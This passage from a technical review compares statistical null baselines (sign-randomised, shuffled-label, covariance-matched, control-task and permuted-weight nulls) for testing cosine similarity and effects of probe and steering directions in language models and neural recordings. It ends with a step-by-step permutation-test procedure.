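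They then steered the model with all 960 directions. Vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they scaled each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. They then measured how far steering shifted the model towards the intended answer in a forced choice. The real vector shifted it by 4.23 on a log-odds scale.

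| Null | Standard deviation of cosines with the real vector | Middle 90% of cosines | Cosines of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effects | Draws that beat the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 |
| Top eight components | 0.338 | −0.55 to 0.57 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | −0.87 to 0.88 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 |

The standard deviation for random directions matches 1/√d for the model's 5,120 dimensions. For directions inside the top eight components, it should be q/√8, where q is the length of the steering vector's projection onto those components. The measured value is 0.338, so about 91% of the vector's squared length lies in the top eight components.

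The sign-randomised cosines are spread almost evenly between −1 and 1. A perfectly even spread has a standard deviation of 0.577 and puts 25% of the values above 0.5. The cosine between two random directions in three-dimensional space has exactly this distribution, so the sign-randomised vectors overlapped with the real one about as much as random directions in three dimensions would.

Luo and colleagues set a significance threshold of 0.01 in advance, with a correction for using three nulls. The steering vector's average effect passed against random directions and against the top components (p = 0.009 for both) but failed against the sign-randomised directions (p = 0.016). It failed because four sign-randomised directions beat it, all of them near-copies whose cosines with it were 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80.

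### Diagnostic A

Luo and colleagues explain the overlap with a quantity they call A. Let u be the steering vector, n the number of pairs, and εᵢ the random sign for pair i.

1. The sign-randomised average is (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢdᵢ, and its component along u is (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ(dᵢ·u).
2. The signs are independent and average zero. The component therefore has mean zero and standard deviation rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over the pairs.
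3. In the squared length of the average, the products of different pairs cancel on average for the same reason. The typical length is rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n.
4. Dividing the spread of the component by the typical length cancels √n and leaves

standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

A² is the share of the pair differences' total squared length that lies along the steering vector. For this vector, A was 0.606, so the share was about 37%.

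Collecting more pairs therefore does not shrink A, just as collecting more statements did not narrow the unpaired null. The approximation is most accurate when the pair differences have similar lengths, because step 4 treats the length of the average as fixed.

A is the paired counterpart of the earlier variance formula, with one important difference. The signs act on the differences themselves, without first subtracting their mean. If C is the covariance of the dᵢ around their mean d̄, then

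A² = (uᵀCu + ‖d̄‖²) / (tr C + ‖d̄‖²)

(our own rearrangement). The mean difference appears in full in both the numerator and denominator, so A rises as the pairs become more consistent. Good pairs also cancel what their two members share, such as topic and wording, which lowers tr C and raises A further.

If all 128 pairs had exactly the same difference, every sign-randomised average would be a multiple of that difference, and after rescaling, about half of the null directions would be identical to the real vector. The p-value would then be about one half, even though the concept is perfectly consistent. Counting how many null cosines exceed the observed one largely avoids the leak in unpaired data, but it would fail here. A statistic that included the length of the average, which cosine discards, would still detect the concept, because the sign-flipped averages are much shorter than the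 real one.

Luo and colleagues checked A on 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, simulating 4,000 sign-randomised directions for each.

| Dataset and model | Layers | A | Simulated standard deviation | Share of cosines of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | 8 to 32 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 0.44 to 0.92 | 15% to 48% |
| Compliance with harmless requests, Qwen3-14B | 8 to 32 | 0.78 to 0.97 | 0.64 to 0.87 | 32% to 46% |
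| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 6 to 22 | 0.44 to 0.98 | 0.45 to 0.92 | 15% to 47% |

The correlation between A and the simulated standard deviation was 0.979, with an average error of 0.075. Their earlier formula, based on a signal-to-noise ratio, matched the first steering vector by coincidence, but its correlation across the 21 cases was only 0.26. All 21 cases come from two related series of Qwen models, so how large A is in other families is unknown. Still, the smallest standard deviation in the set was 0.44, about thirty times what random directions would give.

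Balancing the flips also removes the leak. In a separate set of experiments, Luo and colleagues flipped exactly eight pairs in every block of sixteen. Balanced signs sum to zero, so the mean difference cancels, and by the derivation above the standard deviation becomes roughly √(uᵀCu / tr C). This resembles subtracting the class means before shuffling, and it has the same drawback. The real labelling, in which no pair is flipped, is not one of the balanced labellings, so the usual guarantee behind a permutation p-value no longer applies directly. With balanced signs, a vector for continuing English text in French passed the full set of tests in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so a steering vector can beat a null of this kind.

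### How much alignment a steering effect needs

Because Luo and colleagues had steered with all 960 null directions, they could plot each direction's effect against its cosine with the real vector.

| Average cosine with the real vector | Number of directions | Average effect | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
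| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (the real vector) | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |

As cosine similarity to the steering vector increases, the effect rises steeply at first and then flattens. Directions with a cosine of 0.30 have only 9% of their squared length along the steering vector, yet they produced 73% of its effect. Their average effect of 3.07 is above 2.35, the 95th percentile for random directions. So beating the random baseline shows that a vector does better than directions nearly orthogonal to it, but many other directions would also beat it.

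Reversing the steering vector moved the outcome to −3.90, so the vector was not merely disturbing the model. The rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94 among the sign-randomised directions and 0.84 among those in the top components, but only 0.16 among random directions, because their cosines hardly vary. The pooled curve is descriptive, because the three kinds of direction differ in more than their alignment. It covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

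Luo and colleagues warn against concluding that a null with such high alignment is invalid. Whether the p-value of 0.016 is correct depends on exchangeability, meaning that swapping the members of a pair would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true. The cosines don't affect whether the p-value is correct, but they do limit which alternatives the test can tell apart. If the vector fails to beat null directions with cosines of 0.8 and 0.9, we still know little about whether it beats directions unrelated to the concept. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the distribution of null cosines beside the p-value, which requires only the stored activations.

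### Scrambled labels against a covariance-matched control

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, compared two of the nulls by their effect on a model's output instead of by cosine. The paper examines whether a model draws on what produced its answer when it explains that answer. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen option X, which was always wrong. In Llama 3.2 3B, this cue raised the rate of answering X by 64 percentage points, but fewer than 1% of the model's explanations attributed the answer to the cue.

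To find the cue in the activations, Eftekharizadeh ran each question twice, once with the cue naming a wrong option X and once with it naming another wrong option X′, and recorded the difference between the two activations. Eftekharizadeh then used least squares to fit one vector per option letter to these differences. The cue direction for a new question is the vector for X′ minus the vector for X. On held-out questions, these directions accounted for 95% of the squared length of the differences.

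Eftekharizadeh erased the cue direction from the activation at the end of the question and measured how far the probabilities for the explanation's first word moved towards those under the other cue, on a scale where changing the cue itself counts as 1. The shuffled-label control used vectors refitted after scrambling the option letters separately for each training question. The covariance-matched control used directions drawn from a Gaussian with the covariance of the activations at the same position.

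| Direction erased | Effect in each of three runs | Amount removed, relative to the cue direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cue direction | 0.0028 (the same in every run) | 1 |
| Covariance-matched | −0.0010, −0.0003, −0.0007 | about 1.9 |
| Refitted to scrambled labels | 0.0018, 0.0022, 0.0017 | 0.83 to 1.04 |

The cue direction had a clearly larger effect than the covariance-matched directions in all three runs, but directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of its effect. A researcher who used only the covariance-matched control could easily have concluded that the effect was specific to the cue.

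That contrast needs two qualifications. Eftekharizadeh also set a stricter rule, that the null must reproduce less than half of the effect with 95% confidence. Against the covariance-matched null, the cue direction met this rule in only one run of three. The covariance-matched directions also removed nearly twice as much of the activation, so the edits being compared were not equal in size.

The scrambled-label null is not always stricter than the covariance-matched one. In Qwen3 1.7B, erasing the cue direction or the scrambled-label directions had no measurable effect. Erasing the covariance-matched directions had an effect of 0.003 to 0.006, which was distinguishable from zero in two of three runs.

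Scrambled labels may work so well in the Llama model because every refitted direction is still a weighted sum of the real differences between cues. Eftekharizadeh describes the refitted direction as carrying no cue identity, and scrambling does remove the link between a direction and its letter. Since option vectors account for 95% of the differences between cues, about 95% of the squared length of a scrambled direction should lie in the space where the options differ. With at most seven options, that space has at most six dimensions. The typical cosine between a scrambled direction and a direction in that space would then be around 0.4 in absolute value. This estimate is our own, as Eftekharizadeh reports no cosines.

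Erasing a direction also has the same effect as erasing its opposite, so positive and negative overlaps do not average out as they do in steering. In the simplest case, overlap with the direction from X to X′ would explain only about a sixth of the effect. The rest could come from erasing other differences between the options, or from something unrelated to the cue. The result therefore undermines the claim that the effect is specific to one pair of options, but it leaves open whether the explanation uses information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh likewise treats a failed control as "not established" rather than as evidence of absence.

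### A refit with almost no overlap

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They used 4,096-dimensional embeddings of paired responses from a reward model, a network that scores responses by how much people would prefer them. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's. They then fitted a direction shared by all users, plus a correction for each user, with a logistic loss and ridge penalties. They did this on PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, and on Community Alignment, a dataset from a study in five countries.

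As a control, they flipped each pair's label with probability one half, as Luo and colleagues did, and refitted the direction. The refitted direction had a cosine of 0.004 with the real one on PRISM and −0.011 on Community Alignment. The standard deviation for random directions is 0.016 here, so both values are within one standard deviation of zero.

Eldagla and colleagues report one value per dataset, without the spread or the number of draws. If these values are averages over many refits, we can't infer the spread from them, because the average should be zero however widely the cosines vary. If each is a single draw, luck is unlikely to explain why both are within 0.011 of zero, since the probability of that would be about 1 in 8,000 with a spread as wide as in *SteerCheck*. If the cosines are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both datasets, the two values imply that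 it is below about 0.04, with 95% confidence (our own calculation).

A second control also suggests that the null distribution is narrow. Eldagla and colleagues compared their directions with eleven concept vectors, such as confidence and fluency, each computed as a difference in means. The real shared direction exceeded the random-direction threshold, a cosine of about 0.03, for seven of the concepts, while the sign-flipped direction exceeded it for none. The concepts overlap heavily, so these are only a few independent checks. But if the null were several times wider than the random-direction one, the sign-flipped direction would probably have exceeded the threshold for at least one concept.

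The estimator is the most likely reason for the difference. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared direction on two separate halves of the Community Alignment users, the two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, although their scores for response pairs had a correlation of 0.92. Much of each vector's length must therefore lie along directions with so little variance that they barely affect the scores. A lightly penalised probe also puts much of its length along such directions, and the ridge formula gives it a null close to the random-direction null. On these datasets, the difference in means had a cosine of 0.43 to 0.45 with the reward model's own scoring direction, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 for the fitted direction.

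Sample size probably matters less. Luo and colleagues had 128 pairs in 5,120 dimensions, so their real and sign-randomised vectors both lay in the space spanned by the same 128 differences. Sharing that space produces a standard deviation of only about 0.09 by itself, far below 0.577, and A does not shrink with more pairs. Eldagla and colleagues had about 27,000 training pairs for Community Alignment, judging by the size of their test set. With that many pairs, a fitted probe can use the weak components, so sample size may have helped the estimator narrow the null.

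The pairs also differed. In preference data, the two responses can differ in almost any way. The difference in means ranked the preferred response higher in 59% of held-out PRISM pairs and 64% of held-out Community Alignment pairs. If projections onto that direction are roughly normal, the shared preference supplies 5% and 11% of the mean squared projection. The preference would then account for little of the overlap even for a sign-randomised difference in means, though ordinary background variance could still produce some overlap. Computing A on the stored embeddings would separate the influence of the estimator from that of the pairs without refitting.

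Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, reports another case in which removing a direction fitted to permuted labels barely changed a probe's performance. Zhao scored 636 short sentences from −5 (despair) to 5 (peace and connection) and fitted ridge regressions to five sets of embeddings. For one set, a fresh probe explained 79.1% of the variance in the scores before any direction was removed, 49.9% after Zhao removed the fitted direction, and 78.9% after Zhao instead removed a direction fitted to permuted scores.

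The cosines were not necessarily small. Across the five sets, the real direction carried 1.6% to 4.8% of the total variance, so by the earlier formula a shuffled difference in means would have cosines with it of standard deviation 0.13 to 0.22. A direction with a cosine of 0.2 covers only 4% of the real direction's squared length, so removing it should barely affect a probe. But in *SteerCheck*, directions with a cosine of 0.12 had 54% of the steering effect. A shuffled-label control can therefore appear to have little effect when researchers remove it but a large effect when they steer with it.

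### Nulls made from real vectors

Some baselines rearrange existing vectors and need no new fit. Patrawala and colleagues used one of these, a mismatched-token null, for adjacent layers. Its standard deviation was 0.033, which is what random directions would give in about 940 dimensions rather than 4,096. Its mean was −0.004. Rearranging the vectors keeps any constant offset in them, so the null's mean can differ from zero, whereas random directions and label shuffles give a null centred on zero.

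Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, swapped vectors between concepts in CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in the same space. For a caption such as "not a cat", they removed the part of its embedding along "a cat" and kept the remainder, which should represent the negation. The remainders for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.65, compared with 0.00 ± 0.04 for random directions. By this baseline, CLIP has a strong shared direction for "not".

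The remainders were nevertheless not interchangeable. Alshehri and colleagues used each one to rank images, and measured how often an image without the object scored above an image with it. The average was 65% with the correct remainder and 51% with another concept's remainder, compared with 50% for guessing. (The match between this 65% and the cosine of 0.65 is a coincidence.) So vectors can share a much larger component than random directions would, while the part that separates images with the object from images without it is specific to each concept.

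The permuted-weight baseline comes from neuroscience. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) uses it to compare two decoders trained on the activity of neurons in the parietal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys had learned to watch moving dots, signal with one eye movement that they had decided, and show with a later one what they had decided. One decoder was for the timing of the decision and the other for its content. The cosines between the two decoders averaged 0.014 in one monkey and 0.017 in the other. Neither average differed from the null that the researchers built by permuting the timing decoder's weights across neurons 10,000 times per session.

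This null preserves the decoder's sparsity, which matters when many weights are zero, but it ignores correlations between neurons. For the first monkey, with about 133 neurons per session, the permuted cosines should have a standard deviation of about 0.09. The reported p-value implies that the real cosines varied more between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Correlated neurons or genuine differences between sessions could explain the excess. This mismatch did not affect the test, because So and colleagues compared each session's cosine only with the mean of its permuted cosines, not with their spread. A null that is too narrow is a serious problem for a claim that two directions are more aligned than chance, but it is less of a problem for their conclusion, because a cosine that falls within a narrow null also falls within a wider one.

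### Which null answers which question

A baseline of uniformly random directions tests only whether the city probe and the translation probe have a higher cosine than directions chosen without looking at the model. Almost any two probes that favour the same strong components will pass this test. The random-direction baseline is a reasonable approximation for lightly penalised probes with plenty of data, as the reward-model result suggests, but you have to run some refits to know whether it applies.

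Comparing a vector with random directions in the span of the top k principal components shows whether it does better than other vectors in the same high-variance subspace. The answer depends on k, which the researcher has to choose. For a vector that lies entirely in that subspace, the null distribution of cosine similarity has a standard deviation of 0.35 when k is 8 and 0.10 when k is 100.

Drawing random directions from a Gaussian matched to the activations' covariance tests whether following the background variance is enough to produce the observed cosine. This takes little compute, and for an unpaired difference in means it gives nearly the same answer as shuffling the labels. For paired data, the relevant covariance is that of the pair differences, which can differ greatly from the covariance of the activations. Eftekharizadeh's two controls differed in this way.

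Permuting a probe's weights gives a useful baseline for questions about individual coordinates, such as whether two decoders rely on the same neurons. It works poorly for testing whether two probes in a language model are more similar than the activation covariance alone would make them.

Only shuffling the labels and refitting tests whether the same activations and fitting procedure would have produced the cosine from meaningless labels, so it is the natural default for claims that two probes share a concept. With paired data, its results should be reported with A. If A is 0.1, a failure is informative, because the null directions that matched the real one were mostly unrelated to it. If A is 0.9, many of them were copies of the real direction, so the test had little chance of distinguishing them from it.

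## What do control tasks and other earlier uses of random labels add?

The shuffles described so far give each example its own random label, whereas an older baseline from language research gives each word one random label and uses it everywhere the word occurs.

### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. These probes were very accurate. That could mean that ELMo represents parts of speech, but it could also mean that a flexible probe with plenty of training data had learned the task by itself. To tell these apart, they built a control task from the same sentences:

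1. For each distinct word in the corpus, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. Common tags come up more often, as they do in the real data.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. If "run" draws the tag for adjectives, it counts as an adjective in every sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table compares linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), here small neural networks with one hidden layer. It covers both of ELMo's contextual layers and an untrained network that Hewitt and Liang ran on ELMo's input vectors.

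| Activations | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| ELMo, second layer | MLP | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Untrained network | MLP | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |

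On the first layer, the linear probe and the MLP were almost equally accurate, but the MLP learned arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, an MLP did slightly better on the control labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%). Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its part-of-speech selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. The most popular way to restrain such probes was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It didn't help, leaving selectivity at 4.1.

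Selectivity also changed Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's two layers. Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but their control accuracy is also higher there. The paper therefore suggests that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes use it as a shortcut. Probes on the second layer are barely more accurate than probes on the untrained network, but a linear probe's control accuracy is 10.5 points lower than on that network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the second layer have to rely more on what ELMo learned in training.

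### Why a control task is not a full shuffle

A probe can do well on a control task in sentences it has never seen, because the words in them also appeared in training. If the probe can identify the word "run" from the activation, it can output the tag randomly assigned to "run". Its maximum accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

In a full shuffle, "run" might be labelled an adjective in one sentence and a preposition in the next. Nothing in the activations predicts the label, so the probe can fit only chance patterns in its training set. On new sentences, it can't be expected to beat a rule that always guesses the most common tag. Hewitt and Liang contrast their control tasks, which randomise labels by word, with earlier experiments that randomised the label of every example.

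So a control accuracy of 71.2% means that a linear probe can easily read word identity from ELMo, not that it can fit pure noise with that accuracy.

### From accuracy to direction

If a probe succeeds on a control task by recognising words, its direction should reflect differences between words. If the real labels also depend mostly on the word, the direction of a probe trained on them should reflect those differences too. These two directions should then overlap more than the directions of probes trained on real and fully shuffled labels. Hewitt and Liang measured accuracy and did not compare directions, so this is an untested inference.

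For the difference in means, we can estimate the size of the effect with our own extension of the earlier derivation. Suppose that every word occurs equally often, and many times, in the data. A control-task direction is then the difference between two random groups of whole words. The argument for a full shuffle still applies, but with the average activation of each word in place of the individual activations. If B is the covariance of these word averages and u is the real direction, then

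standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √(uᵀBu / tr B)

For the full shuffle, the pooled covariance S replaces B. The control null is therefore wider whenever word identity explains a larger share of the variance along the real direction than of the total variance.

Suppose a real direction carries 4% of the total variance, so its cosines with fully shuffled directions have a standard deviation of 0.20. Suppose also that word identity explains 25% of the total variance. If word identity explains 80% of the variance along the real direction, the control null has a standard deviation of 0.36. If it explains only 5%, the standard deviation is 0.09, and the control task is a more lenient baseline than full shuffling.

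Labels that follow words are an example of the first case. The real difference in means is then a difference between averages of words, so it lies in the same space as the control directions. The same applies to labels that follow topics or sentence templates, if the control task gives each topic or template one random label. For the city statements, a control task could give each country one random label and use it for every statement that names the country. This would be a strict test if most statements about some countries were true and most about others were false. If every country appeared equally often in true and false statements, truth wouldn't follow country, and a full shuffle could easily be stricter.

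A word's contribution to the control null grows with the square of its count, so a handful of very common words like "the" can dominate the control directions. High control accuracy also doesn't guarantee a large cosine, because a lightly penalised probe can have most of its length along directions with little variance, as Eldagla and colleagues' did, and still recognise words.

### The information-theoretic criticism

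Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) challenge the distinction between what a representation contains and what a probe learns in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. On this view, the best probe is the one whose predictions come closest to the true probabilities, and weakening a probe to make it more selective makes the estimate worse.

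A control function, proposed as an alternative to control tasks, leaves the labels alone and removes information from the representation. One version replaces each word's activation with a fixed vector for that word, which removes the context. Since processing data cannot add information, the drop in the probe's performance estimates how much the context contributed.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) defends the original distinction. A probe's average loss, measured as cross-entropy, splits into three parts:

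loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation and is fixed by the task, I(T; R) is the mutual information, and KL is the gap between the probe's predictions and the best possible ones. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, the two explanations Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate. The paper also shows that, with perfect randomisation, control tasks and control functions estimate the mutual information with the same error, apart from constant terms.

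That equivalence requires control labels that are independent of the representation. A full shuffle meets this condition, but Hewitt and Liang's control task does not, because the word determines the label and can be recovered from the representation. If C is the control label, the difference between the control loss and the real loss contains I(T; R) − I(C; R), and the proof sets the second term to zero (this objection is ours). A linear probe predicts 71.2% of control labels in new sentences, so I(C; R) is far from zero.

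The experimental support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper ranked more than 10,000 probe settings for multilingual BERT, another language model, by both criteria. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. The paper calls this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within a single criterion gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But with correlations this low, the two criteria would often choose different probes.

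Control tasks are better suited than control functions to comparing directions because they randomise the labels and leave the activations unchanged. The control probe's weights are therefore in the same coordinates as the real probe's, and we can take a cosine between them. A control function replaces the activations, so the two probes are fitted in different spaces and a cosine between their weights is usually meaningless.

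### Control tasks for interventions

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapts control tasks from prediction to intervention. Its 29 tasks use pairs of English sentences that call for different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". To test a direction, the benchmark replaces the component of the first sentence's activation along that direction with the second sentence's component, then measures how far the model's log-odds shift from "is" to "are".

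They compared several ways of finding the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction to make the intervention succeed, so it uses the model's output, while probes and differences in means use only the activations and the class labels.

Arora and colleagues worried that DAS might be flexible enough to produce any output they asked for, so they kept the two classes in each task and replaced the expected next words with arbitrary ones. In a gender task, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". They couldn't use Hewitt and Liang's construction because the labels in their tasks already depend on the words in the input. Selectivity is the effect on the real words minus the effect on the arbitrary words. The table gives the averages for Pythia 6.9B, the largest model they tested.

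| Method | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Logistic probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| LDA | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random vector | 0.01 | 0.02 |

By raw effect, DAS was almost three times as strong as the probe. After subtracting the control, it came out behind both the probe and the difference in means. DAS also found an effect in a model that had only just been initialised, which has no learned mechanism to find. (The probe's selectivity can exceed its raw effect because some interventions moved the arbitrary words in the wrong direction.)

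Distributed alignment search (DAS) would look excellent against a random vector, which had almost no effect. The control task showed that much of the effect of DAS came from the fitting procedure. When we compare cosines between probe directions, shuffled labels help us avoid the same mistake of overlooking what the fitting procedure contributes.

However, CausalGym's control can't provide a null for cosines between probes, because it changes the output words but not which sentences belong to which class. A probe or a difference in means doesn't use the output words, so refitting it would return the same direction, with a cosine of 1.

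### Random concept vectors

Research on image classifiers also produced early random-label directions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs, and the TCAV scores built on them, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They warned that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV. To guard against this, they retrain the linear classifier, typically 500 times, changing only the random set of comparison images and keeping the same concept images, such as pictures of stripes. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the score they expect if the concept is irrelevant to the class.

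*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version with a real null distribution. It trains random CAVs to separate one random set of images from another, and compares their average TCAV score with that of the concept's CAVs. This is close to a full shuffle, but it leaves out the concept images, so by the earlier theory, the random CAVs follow the covariance of the random images. If pictures of stripes vary along directions where random photographs hardly vary, this null will not reflect that variation.

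Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, came closest to a shuffled-label baseline for directions. They repeatedly shuffle the concept labels among the images in the concept dataset and refit a logistic regression each time. For the real vector and each permuted one, they record how often a small step along it raises the predicted probability of a class. The p-value is the share of permuted vectors whose effect is at least as strong as the real one's, in either direction.

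They tried both tests on concepts that should be irrelevant: colour for the class "apron", and texture for "great white shark".

| Test | Colour for apron: false positives | Texture for shark: false positives |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV's t-test | 100% | 100% |
| Permutation test, uncorrected | 5% | 13% |
| Permutation test, corrected for multiple testing | 0% | 0% |

The t-test's rate stayed at 100% after the same correction. Pfau and colleagues chose the two classes by intuition, so calling a result a "false positive" assumes that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks. With only two negative controls, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the tests is very large.

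They say the t-test fails because the null vectors aren't normally distributed and because it underestimates how much the null varies. We think it also makes the wrong comparison, since it compares the average score with 0.5 rather than with what a meaningless concept would score. Suppose the TCAV scores from 500 retrainings average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is then 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5. But all 500 vectors share the same concept images, and a quirk of those images could shift every score by 0.02. We can find out what a meaningless concept would score with a permutation test, but not by retraining more often, which only makes the average more precise.

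In α-TCAV, Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no values behind TCAV scores with smooth ones. Neither score is a cosine, so these results support refitting on permuted labels in general but don't measure how directions align.

### Cosines between coding directions in the brain

In neuroscience, the parallelism score is a cosine between directions. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, developed it to test whether groups of neurons represent a variable the same way in different situations. They recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had learned how to respond to four images. The rules switched between two contexts without warning. Combining context, reward and action gives eight conditions, and the score for context works as follows:

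1. Pair each of the four conditions in one context with a condition in the other.
2. In each pair, subtract one condition's mean firing rates from the other's. This gives four coding directions, each a difference in means.
3. Average the six cosines between these four directions.
4. Repeat this for all 24 possible pairings and keep the highest average.

Keeping the highest average pushes the parallelism score above zero even for unrelated directions, so any null has to repeat that step. Bernardi and colleagues rerun the whole calculation on randomised data. They considered two ways of randomising the data and used whichever gave the wider null, which for this score was the shuffle.

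In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied the same score to Llama and Qwen models performing a text version of the monkeys' task. They shuffled labels to get a null for decoding accuracy, but used a different null for the parallelism score.

| Null | What it randomises | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
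| Bernardi and colleagues' shuffle | the condition labels of the trials, separately for every neuron | each neuron's overall distribution of firing rates, the number of trials per condition | differences between conditions, correlations between neurons |
| Bernardi and colleagues' geometric model | the positions of the eight condition means, drawn from a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions | the total variance between the means, some of the structure of the noise around them | the arrangement of the means |
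| Zeng and Wang's null | the order of the coordinates, separately in each condition | the set of values in each activation | the match between coordinates in different conditions |

None of these is the shuffled-label null for probes, although Bernardi and colleagues do permute labels. They relabel each neuron independently, which removes the covariance between neurons, whereas the probe null applies each relabelling to whole activations and so preserves the covariance between coordinates. They also rescale every neuron to unit variance, so a single cosine between two shuffled coding directions should have a standard deviation of about 1/√N for N neurons, or 0.05 for 400 neurons. By our calculation, their shuffle is therefore nearly the same as drawing random directions.

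This choice made sense for Bernardi and colleagues because they recorded relatively few neurons at the same time, so they had little information about how the neurons vary together. That reason doesn't apply to a language model, where we observe every coordinate at once.

Zeng and Wang's null has the same weakness as the permuted decoder weights described earlier, because its cosines have roughly the same spread as those of random directions. But their main comparison doesn't depend on this null alone. Just before each new stimulus, the parallelism score for context was about 0.60 in sessions where the models failed to infer a switch from a single error, and about 0.70 in sessions where they succeeded. Zeng and Wang tested that difference by permuting which sessions counted as successes. A null that is too narrow casts doubt on how far each score is above chance, but not on the difference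 between the two groups.

Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and context is one of those splits. Bernardi and colleagues also warn against using the scores of the other splits as the null for context. The splits overlap, so their scores are correlated, and all of the scores come from the same unaltered data. They show how context ranks among the other variables, but not what score to expect by chance. Similarly, cosines between a truth probe and probes for other concepts can't replace refitting on shuffled labels.

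## How is a permutation test for the cosine between two probes run?

For the city probe and the translation probe, the permutation test runs as follows.

1. Run the language model once and store the activations. They stay fixed for the rest of the test.
2. Fit both probes on the real labels, express both weight vectors in the same coordinates, and compute the observed cosine.
3. Decide which null hypothesis to test, since this determines which labels to shuffle.
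4. Randomly reassign those labels, keeping the number in each class the same.
5. Refit every probe whose labels have changed, and repeat every choice that used the labels, such as the penalty, the layer or the number of training steps.
6. Orient each refitted probe from shuffled "false" to shuffled "true". Don't flip it to agree with the other probe.
7. Compute the cosine and store it.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 B times, then count how many stored cosines are at least as extreme as the observed one.

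### Why the refit has to include everything

Step 5 takes a lot of computation, but shortening it can cause problems. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. They had models answer questions in 75 social roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank, and sorted the roles into five levels by social scale. Their axis is the mean hidden state of the large-scale roles minus that of the small-scale ones. In Qwen3-8B, the roles' positions along this axis had a rank correlation of 0.947 with their levels.

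Qin and colleagues found that none of 20,000 shuffles matched that correlation when they kept the axis fixed and shuffled only the levels, but 13% did when they rebuilt the axis from each shuffled set of levels. An axis built from any labelling tends to place that labelling's "large" roles above its "small" ones, and only the second test accounts for this.

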